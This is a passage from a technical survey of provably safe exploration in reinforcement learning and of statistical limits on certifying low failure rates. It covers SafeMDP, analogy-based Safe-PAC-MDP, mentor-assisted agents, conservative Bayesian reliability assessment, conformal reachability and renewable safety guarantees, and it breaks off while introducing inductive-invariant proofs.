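Suppose a machine has two buttons. One is harmless, and the other destroys the machine the first time anyone presses it. The learner knows this but not which button is which, and it must press one. As with the three-state machine, every learner then makes the wrong choice at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons.

No transition in this example is rare, since the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, is 1. A learner that could reset would need only one press to tell the buttons apart. Without resets, knowing p_min doesn't help, because the methods that use it have to try each action many times. Even a method that drops an action after the first accident it causes requires the learner to survive that accident.

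If we add a third button, "wait", which the learner knows to be harmless, the learner can survive forever by waiting. But waiting produces the same data on both machines, so the learner never finds out which of the other buttons is safe. That information has to come from outside, for example from a similar machine or a person who knows this one. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) make the general point in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee the safety of even the first step.

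They also warn against guarantees that cover only one step at a time, because a small risk repeated at every step makes eventual failure certain, as with the slippery button. A stronger guarantee limits the probability of failure over the entire run to δ, however long the run lasts.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel require that a learner recalled at a random moment be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9. For a helicopter, this means it can probably still land when the experimenter ends the flight. The learner starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. The 0.9 is an average over these environments and over chance events during the run.

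Exploration can be unsafe even if a way back exists in every possible environment. In one example, the return path leads through one of two states with equal probability, and the agent has no way of knowing which, so it can't reliably choose the policy that would take it back.

Averaging the possible environments into a single model doesn't work either. A door on the way home might, with equal odds, either always open or never open. In the averaged model, each try has a one-half chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps trying gets through with probability 1. In reality, the probability is one half, because a door that fails to open once will never open.

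Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious approximation, which plans with the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the possible environments disagree. At the door, the penalty is one half per attempt, which lowers the calculated probability of getting home from 1 to 0. The true probability is one half, so the approximation is safe, but it may rule out trips that would have met the requirement.

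The belief must also link different states. If it treats the dynamics of each state as independent, the learner can't find out anything about a state before visiting it, when it may be too late to avoid harm. Since the guarantee is an average over the belief, it doesn't protect against a hazard that the belief assigns zero probability.

### Enlarging a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) links states through a regularity assumption that similar states are about equally safe. In its example, a rover exploring unknown terrain can predict exactly where each action will take it, but not how safe the ground is there. The rover must stay in map cells whose safety value is at or above a threshold, and it can measure this value, with some noise, in the cells it visits.

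The method, called SafeMDP, repeats a few steps:

1. The rover starts in a set of cells that are known to be safe and between which it can travel in both directions.
2. From its measurements, it calculates a lower and an upper limit for the safety value of each cell. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and attaches an error margin to each estimate.
3. It certifies a new cell as safe if the lower limit at a nearby safe cell is high enough that the value can't fall below the threshold over the distance between them. For this, the designer has to supply a number L, the most that the value can change per unit of distance.
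4. It may enter a certified cell only if it can get there from the current set and return through certified cells. This keeps it out of a harmless crater with walls too steep to climb.
5. Among the cells where a good measurement could certify new ground, it drives to the one whose value is most uncertain, measures there and starts again.

Suppose the cells lie in a row, the threshold is 0, and the value changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. The rover starts in cell 0 with a lower limit of 2.5. Cells 1 and 2 must then have values of at least 1.5 and 0.5, so they are safe. In cell 2, the lower limit is 1.3, which is enough to show that cell 3 is safe, but not enough to show that cell 4 is. In cell 3, the lower limit is only 0.4, so the value of cell 4 could be as low as −0.6, and the rover stops exploring. It stops even if the true value of cell 4 is 0.3 and there is a kilometre of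 safe ground beyond it.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually certifies all the ground that can be shown to be safe by this kind of reasoning, up to a chosen accuracy. This is possible because the measured value falls as the rover approaches a steep slope, so the rover can detect the danger before reaching it. There would be no such warning before it pressed a button that destroys the machine.

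As with p_min, no amount of data can confirm that the designer's value for L is safe, because there may be a cliff between the next two cells. A cautious designer can choose a larger L, but this reduces exploration. With L = 2, the first measurement in the example certifies one new cell, compared with two when L = 1.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues extended the idea to continuous control in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). The safe region consists of states from which the controller is sure to return the system to a stable position. The method shows this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system returns, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. Data from inside the region improve the model of the dynamics, which lets the method certify a larger region. In a simulation, the learner improved its control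 of an upright pendulum without letting it fall.

### Practising on a lower rope

The Gaussian process methods described so far assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state. Roderick and colleagues drop that assumption. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, the walker can learn everything needed to cross the high rope by practising on the low one.

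The learner receives a list of such analogies. Each one matches the outcomes of one state-action pair to those of another and limits how much their probabilities can differ in total. The learner also starts with a set of safe actions and knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It still has to discover which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every action is dangerous, such as having lost one's balance.

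Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions:

- It never takes a dangerous action, at any step of an unlimited run.
- The number of steps at which its expected discounted reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy is limited by a polynomial in the size of the environment, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/p_min and a few other quantities.

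The best safe policy here is the one that earns the most reward while using only actions from which the agent can return safely to the starting set with probability 1.

Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), meets this definition under five assumptions. Besides the starting set, it needs a known lower bound on p_min, because the learner can't approve an action until it has ruled out every dangerous outcome. If p_min is 0.01, the dynamics of two analogous actions may differ by at most a quarter of that, 0.0025. An outcome that never occurs on the low rope then has a probability of at most 0.0025 on the high rope, and since every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, it must be impossible there too. The other assumptions are that the agent can travel around safe regions reasonably quickly, that all safe actions are reachable from the starting set, and that every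 step of a return path is closely enough analogous to an action already known to be safe.

The theorem shows that such learning is possible, but it requires an impractical number of samples. For a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the required number per state-action pair is at least about 200 billion times the number of states, ignoring constant factors. Roderick and colleagues say they weren't aiming for a tight bound, and they ran their experiments with what they call realistic settings.

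They compared ASE with three standard learners in a grid world with islands of safe cells and in a simple platform game. The standard learners also received the analogies but did not use them to stay safe. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each learner encountered.

| Learner | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE (explores where high reward still seems possible) | 85 | 83 |
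| R-Max (explores everything) | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy (sometimes acts at random) | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Every standard learner had more than 80 accidents in each environment, which is far too many for a task like tightrope walking, where one fall can be fatal. ASE had none, which is good evidence that it works when its analogies are right, as they were in these environments. A wrong analogy can make an unsafe action seem safe. For example, if a high rope sways in a wind that doesn't reach the low one, practice on the low rope can make the walker confident about a step that is unsafe on the high one.

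### Learning the dynamics in a single run

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers a drone or car with unknown dynamics that can never be reset. At any time, many models of the dynamics still fit the data. The agent looks for a plan that avoids all obstacles and ends in a known safe set under all of these models. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state where the models' predictions differ.

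Such a plan is informative whatever happens. If the drone ends up where that one model predicted, it can take a measurement where the uncertainty is large. If it ends up somewhere else, the deviation shows that the model was wrong. The drone doesn't have to fly back to the safe set after each measurement, as long as it always has a plan for getting back.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the drone satisfies all constraints at every step and, after a finite number of rounds, finds a policy that is close to optimal over a limited planning horizon. The bound on the learning time can grow exponentially with that horizon if small deviations grow over time. In simulated drone flight and car racing, the method's total loss in tracking accuracy was about a tenth that of two simpler methods.

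These results rely on a known starting set, a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, and a known limit on random disturbances. The limit on disturbances rules out rare disasters. Gusts of wind may push the drone unpredictably, but the designer assumes that none will ever exceed a certain strength. Flying on calm days can't confirm this assumption. Leaving a transition out of a shield's model is the same kind of claim, that something will never happen.

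In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the calculations easier by checking a policy against a finite number of randomly drawn models. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, so a policy that is safe under all of them, with some margin, is also safe in reality. In a system with four state variables, a 95 percent guarantee requires at least 8,900 models if the known limit on the prior model's error is 2 (in the units of the theorem), and at least 240 trillion if it is 4. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough.

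The guarantee also allows occasional visits to bad states, because it only keeps the expected cost of each episode below a threshold. Suppose entering a bad state costs 1 and the threshold is 0.01. A learner can then enter a bad state in one out of every hundred episodes on average and still meet the guarantee. Someone also has to reset the system by hand between episodes.

In two simulated tasks, the method kept the cost within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car, starting from a policy trained on recorded drives. The car improved its performance and stayed within the cost limit in all three training runs. The theorem covers only the Gaussian process version, so these runs are the only evidence for the car.

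### When nobody can list the bad states

In the rover example, the learner doesn't know which cells are bad, but it can measure how close each one is to being bad. People who judge safety, however, usually say only "safe" or "unsafe". *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, run over cables or vacuum up its owner's belongings. The owner will answer questions about situations the robot has seen, but only between cleaning sessions.

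Without any regularity in which situations are safe, the owner's answers wouldn't help the robot judge new ones. If every assignment of "safe" and "unsafe" is possible, then any situation the owner hasn't judged could be either, whatever the answers so far. A robot that never sees exactly the same camera image twice would have to ask about every image, even after a million answers.

Bennett and colleagues therefore assume that the true rule belongs to a known, limited class, such as rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Each of the owner's answers eliminates the rules that contradict it. The robot uses only policies that are safe under all the remaining rules, or a fallback known to be safe, such as standing still. Within these limits, it seeks out situations where the remaining rules give different results and asks the owner about them after the session.

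If the true rule is in the class and the answers are correct, the robot is certain never to take an unsafe action, because it never relies on a rule that is merely the most likely one. With high probability, its final policy is also close to the best safe one. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the number of sessions grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. In a small test environment where the true rule was in the learner's class by design, the learner took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered.

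In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) object that a safe fallback doesn't always exist. A racing driver one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h has no safe action left. Their method assumes instead that a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly, limits how much the situation can change in one step. The probability that an action is safe depends on a score, which is again a weighted sum of features. The agent accepts an action only if its score would stay acceptable until the end of the episode, even if every remaining step lowered it as much as possible.

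The required margin therefore grows with the number of steps left. If each cautious step can lower the score by 0.01, an agent with 50 steps left needs a margin of 0.5, and one with 5,000 steps left needs 50. But in this model the score can't exceed the square root of the number of features, which is 10 for 100 features. The guarantee can therefore cover an episode of limited length, but it can cover an endless run only if the cautious policy can stop the situation from changing at all.

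Wachi and colleagues tested their method in 100 random grid worlds, with 50 steps per episode. An agent that only pursued reward took 26.8 unsafe actions on average. One that checked only the safety of its next action took 3.3, because it sometimes ended up where no safe action was left. The agent that looked ahead to the end of the episode took no unsafe actions. It earned 76 percent as much reward as the agent that only pursued reward, while the agent that looked one step ahead earned 86 percent as much.

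### Asking for help

A learner can also get the missing information from a mentor, which may be a human or an existing controller with a good safety record. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study such a learner, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that considers many possible models of the world. It sets aside the least probable models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the rest. At any step, it can let the mentor act instead.

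If an action would cause something that has never happened before, some model fits everything the agent has observed but predicts that this event will ruin all future rewards. The agent avoids the action as long as it takes that model seriously. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause an unprecedented event of the kind its designers are worried about. The designers don't need to describe such events precisely. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.

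The mentor doesn't have to know the best policy but must avoid disasters, because a disaster the mentor has already caused is no longer unprecedented. The agent is also cautious about harmless novelties, including better ways of doing the task that the mentor never tried. Because deferral disappears only in the limit, the mentor can't tell in advance when it will be safe to leave.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) count the questions an agent asks a mentor. In each round, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities across rounds high.

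They find that, in general, an agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of all rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For example, an agent might face a new machine every morning with one harmless and one fatal button, where earlier machines give no clue about which is which. If it guesses on 20 mornings, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all.

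Better results are possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, and if knowledge about one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. The total number of questions may still keep growing, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. The result also guarantees little safety if the mentor is careless.

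### Safe regions that stay out of reach

A cautious learner may never find the best safe policy, even with unlimited time. A cyclist is safe when standing still and fairly stable when riding fast, but has to pass through the wobbly speeds in between, so a learner that had to be certain of every step would never start riding. Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. therefore compare their learners only with safe policies that can be reached from the starting ones through a continuous series of safe policies. A "near-optimal" cautious learner is close to the best of these reachable policies, which may be worse than the best safe policy overall.

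Finding a safe starting set can also be hard. A cleaning robot can stand still, but a plane can't stop in mid-air, and a doctor can't assume that giving a patient no treatment is safe. Then someone has to establish by other means that an existing policy is safe. If they are wrong, the learner may fail before it has collected any data.

Regularity is harder to justify for a software agent with a command line than for a rover. One command may delete a temporary folder while another that differs by a single character deletes the user's documents, so a similarity measure based on the text would be useless. A better measure would have to compare what the commands do, which requires much of the knowledge the agent is supposed to be learning. The agent could instead ask a person before running any unfamiliar command, but it would have to recognize which commands are unfamiliar, and the person would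 have to notice when a single character makes a command harmful.

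## Probabilistic guarantees over a limited horizon

A designer who can't justify a transition graph, a bound on p_min or a measure of similarity can still offer the weaker guarantee that the agent will avoid bad states for H steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This requirement is finitary and therefore learnable, and a tester can check it for a finished policy using clean runs alone.

### What a failure-free test shows

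The earlier rule that n clean steps put the hazard rate below about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, comes from a short calculation. If a policy has the same hazard rate p at every step, independently of what happened before, the probability of n clean steps is (1 − p)^n. The tester rules out every p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The boundary lies where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

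because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At 99 percent confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and at 99.9 percent it is 6.9/n. If the test had included one failure, the 95 percent limit would be about 4.7/n.

Three million clean steps therefore support a hazard rate below one in a million. The table shows the remaining risk if the rate equals this limit.

| Further steps | Probability of at least one failure |
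|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 26% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

The true risk may be much smaller, or zero, but the test doesn't show that. To show that the risk over H further steps is at most ε, the tester needs about 3H/ε clean steps. For a bound of 1 percent, the test has to be about 300 times as long as the period the guarantee covers.

If the hazard changes during a run, for example because a battery runs down, the tester can treat each complete run of H steps as one trial. The tester then needs 3/ε clean runs, which is the same total number of steps. The runs have to be independent and start under the same conditions as in real use, and they provide no evidence about what happens after step H. The arithmetic is the same whether a trial is a button press, a flight or a task for an AI agent.

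### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the usual requirement for life-critical computer systems as a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails at random because its inputs vary at random. A system that fails in one of a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for that failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system is at least this reliable would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred during the test.

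Butler and Finelli also consider whether a tester could extrapolate from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per day would need 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software already handles ten or more inputs per second in normal operation, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

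Another idea is to have several teams each write a version of the same program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail on one in 100,000 inputs, independently, they fail together on one in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, since testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety level, but also warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

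Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer initially treats all failure rates alike, the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ clean hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. (The 3/n rule is gloomier because it uses the highest failure rate the test doesn't exclude, while this formula averages over all rates.)

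Littlewood and Strigini then calculate how optimistic the observer would have to be at the start to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50 percent chance of surviving a million more. They write that "we must initially believe it was a 10^6 system." Before the test, one set of beliefs that is just optimistic enough already gives the system a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this only to 50 percent.

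### What the prior has to contain

Assessors usually know something before testing, such as how the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. An assessor may only be able to say, "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand." *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that many prior distributions fit this statement, and that the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to unknown transition probabilities in a model of a robot, where operators will only ever collect data free of catastrophic failures.

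Since even a low failure rate leads to eventual failure, a promise about the distant future requires a prior that gives some probability to a hazard of exactly zero. Suppose the assessor gives this a probability of θ and makes no claim about the rest. In the worst case, the remaining 1 − θ is concentrated on a single hazard rate q. After n clean steps, the probability of surviving m more is then

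[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The table gives the lowest value this can take for any q when θ is 0.9.

| Further steps | Guaranteed probability of survival |
|---|---|
| one tenth of the test | 0.996 |
| as many as in the test | 0.974 |
| 10 times as many | 0.927 |
| 100 times as many | 0.905 |
| forever | 0.9 |

The test improves the guarantee for periods about as long as the test itself, but in the last row the guarantee is only the assessor's original 0.9. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern under more detailed prior beliefs. As the horizon grows, the guaranteed reliability falls to the lowest probability of faultlessness compatible with the beliefs and the data, or to zero if the software has ever failed.

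A high θ is easiest to defend for simple systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough for an assessor to be 70 percent confident that it has no faults. Such confidence would be hard to justify for a neural network that steers a car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* assumes that AI systems sometimes fail in operation and adapts the method to records that include failures.

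The assessor also needs to consider whether the tests are independent. If they are all effectively the same test, a system that fails on a tenth of all inputs passes any number of them with probability 0.9. A good system with a hazard rate of one in 100,000 passes n independent tests with probability (1 − 0.00001)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. A very long clean record can therefore start to look like evidence that the tests are repetitive. In examples from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a cautious assessor's confidence in a bound rises with the number of clean tests, then falls towards zero. This doesn't happen if the assessor assigns some probability to the system being faultless, because a faultless system passes any number of tests with probability 1.

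Evidence also loses value when the system moves to a new setting. In an autonomous vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a thousand clean scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one, even though adverse scenarios are less common in the new setting.

### Requirements that expire

A designer can give less weight to the distant future instead of setting a fixed deadline. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), which Littman and his co-authors introduced in 2017, every "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability r at each step. "Always not bad" is then true if the run has reached no bad state by the time the requirement expires. With r = 0.001, the requirement lasts 1,000 steps on average.

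On the two-button machine, always pressing the slippery button meets this requirement with probability about r/(r + p). This probability is 0.09 if p is one in a hundred and 0.999 if p is one in a million, although the same policy satisfies the original requirement with probability 0. As with discounted rewards, the learner then doesn't have to find out which button is slippery.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Uniform continuity, which G ¬bad lacks, means that for every tolerance ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other.

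In the proof, H is chosen for a tolerance of ε/2, and every run is cut off after H steps and continued in an arbitrary fixed way. This changes the objective's value by at most ε/2, so an objective that depends only on the first H steps can replace the original. The learner then treats the entire history so far as the current state and receives a single reward at step H. This is an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon, for which PAC algorithms exist. A policy within ε/2 of the optimum for the substitute is within 3ε/2 of it for the original, so the tolerances have to be slightly smaller, which only affects the constants.

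For the expiring "always" with r = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, the horizon in the proof is about 4,600 steps. If a formula contains two such operators, the horizon rises to 4.6 million steps, because it must be long enough for both to expire at the same step. The proof shows that learning is possible, but its method would be infeasible in practice. Even with two states and two actions, the number of 4,600-step histories has about 2,770 digits. For the single expiring "always", a learner can use discounted rewards instead.

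The theorem also covers several published methods that translate LTL formulas into discounted rewards. The optimal policy for those rewards is optimal for the formula only in the limit, as the discount factors approach 1. For any fixed factors, the designer therefore gets a PAC guarantee for the substitute, which may differ from the original requirement in exactly the cases where failure comes late. (Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, though the only exception that Yang and colleagues give is an artificial one.)

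Discounting can even favour a policy that is certain to fail. Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 1 per step until it destroys the machine, which brings a one-time penalty of 1,000 and ends all further rewards. A slow policy earns 0.99 per step and never fails. The table shows their total discounted rewards.

| Policy | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, certain to fail at step 1,000 | 99.95 | 47 |
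| Fast, certain to fail at step 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Slow, never fails | 99 | 9,900 |

With γ = 0.99, the fast policy ranks higher even if it fails at step 1,000. To reverse this ranking, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 23,000, or to more than 500 million if the failure came at step 2,000. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects the ranking for the early failure but not for the late one. No fixed combination of penalty and discount factor ranks the policies correctly for every possible delay.

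### Conformal reachability

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee of safety over a fixed number of steps K for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Its method, ReCORS, trains a neural network to predict how the system moves and measures the network's errors on new runs. ReCORS then draws a margin around each predicted state and checks whether any state within the margins is unsafe.

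The margins come from conformal prediction. Suppose we have recorded the prediction error from each of 1,000 calibration runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 errors. A margin as large as the 901st smallest recorded error therefore contains the true state with at least 90 percent probability. The guarantee holds for any dynamics and any network, but a poor network makes the margins too wide to be useful.

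To cover an entire run, the method can divide the permitted 10 percent chance of failure among the K steps. But a new error may exceed the largest of 1,000 recorded errors with a probability of up to 1/1,001, so if every step gets an equal share, 1,000 runs can cover a horizon of at most 100 steps. Ma and colleagues also calibrate the largest weighted error over the whole run, but in most of their tests the two techniques gave nearly the same results.

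The check covers one starting state at a time, so the method repeats it for N random starting states. If α is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample of starts, the theorem says that a run is safe for K steps with a probability of at least

(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, these settings can't certify a probability above 0.83. (The theorem also assumes that the margins are reliable for each starting state, whereas conformal prediction only ensures this on average over all starts. Subtracting α from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − α repairs this. It lowers the maximum by only 0.003, but costs more when fewer starts pass.)

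During training, ReCORS rewards the policy for staying safe within the margins and gradually lengthens the horizon. Ma and colleagues compared it with five other learning methods on seven simulated tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they could certify the ReCORS policy for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the other policies had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

In the drone tasks, some of the other policies matched the certified safety of ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. When other methods earned more reward than ReCORS, they were much less safe. The ReCORS policies rarely violated the constraints over horizons far longer than the certified ones. This is encouraging, but it is ordinary test evidence, so the 3/n rule applies to it.

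### The cost of meeting a risk limit exactly

A safety constraint on average cost can allow rare disasters. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 in every run has the same average cost as one that incurs a cost of 10 in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. A chance constraint instead requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies how many samples it takes to learn a policy that meets such a constraint exactly, rather than to within a small error.

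The method tracks how much of its budget a run has left. It works backwards from the end of the run to calculate, for each state, an upper limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. The calculation assumes the least favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, including those for transitions the learner has never observed. The learner uses the same samples for all candidate policies, so it doesn't have to test each one separately. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

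The guarantee compares the result with the best policy whose risk is at most δ − ρ, where ρ is a safety margin. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of samples is

|S||A| · (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²))

where ε is the permitted loss of reward. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no learner can do substantially better. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 10 billion for a margin of 0.01 and a trillion for a margin of 0.001. The margin can't be larger than δ, because a risk can't be negative. For a permitted risk of one in a million, the upper bound thus rises to at least 10^18 samples. The lower bound concerns the hardest environments, however, and doesn't show that every constraint this strict is so expensive.

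The results don't extend to G ¬bad. Lu and Yi discount the costs, so with γ = 0.99, a single accident of cost 1 counts for less than 0.01 against the budget if it happens after step 458. A budget of zero would rule out any accident, but no policy would pass, because the method needs part of the budget to cover the neglected future and rounding errors. The guarantee also assumes a generative model, a known limit on the number of successors of each action, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimization problem, which may take a very long time.

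### Choosing the horizon and the risk

If an accident is repairable, the designer can weigh its harm against the benefits of the system, and a poor choice of H or ε becomes apparent in time to correct it. If it is irreversible, later successes can't make up for it, so H has to cover the whole period in which it could happen, across all copies of the system. Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 robots for ten years and accepts a 1 percent chance that any of them ever kills someone. The risk per robot-year can then be at most about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, the company would need three million robot-years without a death to demonstrate that the risk is this low.

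A deadline also permits harm that begins just before it. On the loading platform with the pit, a robot can be sliding towards the edge at step 100 and still meet the requirement "no bad state in the first 100 steps". The designer can prevent this by also requiring the robot to be in the dock at step 100. The requirement is still finitary, and if the dock is known to be safe, the robot can stay there indefinitely.

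Very small values of ε deserve suspicion. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) points out that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong". Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is mistaken and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. A smaller ε would hardly change this figure, but a second, independent analysis might.

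### Renewing the guarantee

Certifiers can also limit each guarantee to a short period and renew it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this argument for aviation. A successful aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights, but test pilots might complete only 1,000 before certification. At that point, the regulator only needs confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have developed this idea for autonomous vehicles, with a staged release whose size depends on the current guarantee.

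Over many periods, the risks add up. If the risk in period k is ε_k, given survival until then, the system survives all periods with probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)…

If no risk ε_k equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum of the ε_k is finite. The table compares four schedules for a machine whose guarantee is renewed every year. The last column gives the testing time needed to support the guarantee for year 10 at 95 percent confidence.

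| Risk in year k | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk forever | Clean machine-years needed for year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 100% | 300 |
| 1% / k | 5.1% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 1% / k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 30,000 |
| 1% / 2^(k−1) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 153,600 |

The last two schedules would provide a permanent guarantee, but they require testing to grow without limit. The machine's own clean record doesn't grow fast enough. After k clean years, the 3/n rule limits the hazard to 3/k per year, and the sum of these limits is infinite. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the same result. After one clean year, the probability of surviving the second is 1/2, then 2/3 for the third, 3/4 for the fourth and so on. The probability of surviving through year K is therefore 1/K, which approaches zero as K grows. Each certificate also has a 5 percent chance of resting on an unusually lucky test, and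 these chances accumulate in the same way unless the confidence level rises too.

An assessor who starts with a probability of 0.9 that the hazard is zero can bound the total risk over all future years at 0.1, but could have done so before any testing. Renewing the guarantee can't make up for the missing knowledge about the distant future.

It does give the certifier regular opportunities to stop. If operators report a near miss in year three, or the machine is about to move to a new setting, the certifier can refuse to extend the guarantee. For irreversible harm, this only helps if some warning comes before the first accident, and in the slippery button example there is none. The system must also be able to shut down safely when a period ends. A designer can build this into the requirement for each period, as with the robot that has to be back in its dock.

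## Proving safety instead of learning it

Testing supports a permanent guarantee only if the amount of testing grows without limit. A mathematical proof can cover an endless run because it starts from a description of how the system works instead of a record of what it has done.

### How a proof covers infinitely many steps

Proofs of invariance properties usually rely on an inductive invariant. This is a condition on the state that meets three requirements:

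- It is true at the start.
- It is false in every bad state.
- If it is true before a step, it is still true after the step, whatever the environment does.

A condition like this is true at every step, by the same induction as for the platform robot's safe set, so the run never reaches a bad state. A checker only has to check single steps.

Suppose the designer of the two-button machine knows that left is the slippery button and writes a program to operate the machine. The program keeps a counter, which starts at 0. At each step, it presses right if the counter is even and left if it is odd, and then adds 2 to the counter.

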